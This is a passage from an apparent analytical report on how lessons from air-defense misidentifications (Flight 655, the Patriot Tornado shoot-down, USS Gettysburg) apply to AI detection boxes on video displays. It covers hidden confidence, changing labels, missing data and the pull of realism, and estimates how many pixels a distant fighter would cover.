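| Hidden uncertainty | The Tornado's missile symbol did not show how narrowly the aircraft met the criteria | A box can look the same at a score of 0.51 and at 0.99 |
| Changing labels | Flight 655's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 | A box can flicker, change its label or jump to another vehicle |
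| Missing data shown as fact | An empty IFF field on USS Gettysburg did not show whether the jet or the ship's equipment had failed | An area without boxes looks empty even if cloud hid it from the software |
| Preference for realism | People expected more from lifelike displays than they got | A box on real video may seem as reliable as the video |

The evidence is strongest for the lesson about hidden uncertainty, because people found more targets when the highlights varied with the software's confidence. None of these experiments tested whether changing labels lead people to approve the wrong object. The Army's researchers made their boxes jitter four times a second to imitate current software, but each box stayed on the same figure.

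Missing data may be the easiest problem to fix. The console could shade the parts of an image that are unclear or that the software has not searched, just as a radar display could show where the ship has no coverage.

The parallel with naive realism is the weakest. Yeh found that more realistic images did not directly increase people's trust in the cues. People also tend to ask for realistic icons that serve them badly, but the soldiers in the Army's test disliked the soft glow that had worked well in the laboratory.

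The picture itself could be an advantage in air defense. The Patriot and Gettysburg crews had only radar tracks and missing replies, and a camera would have given them evidence from a different kind of sensor. But the picture would have to show enough detail. Seen from the front at 20 nautical miles, a fighter 45 feet wide covers about 0.02 degrees. A camera with 1,000 pixels across a 10-degree view would show it about two pixels wide. Zoomed in to one degree, the same camera would show it about 21 pixels wide, perhaps enough to tell wings from a missile's body in clear air. At two pixels, an operator would see a labeled box around a dot and could check the label no better than the Patriot crew could check its symbol.
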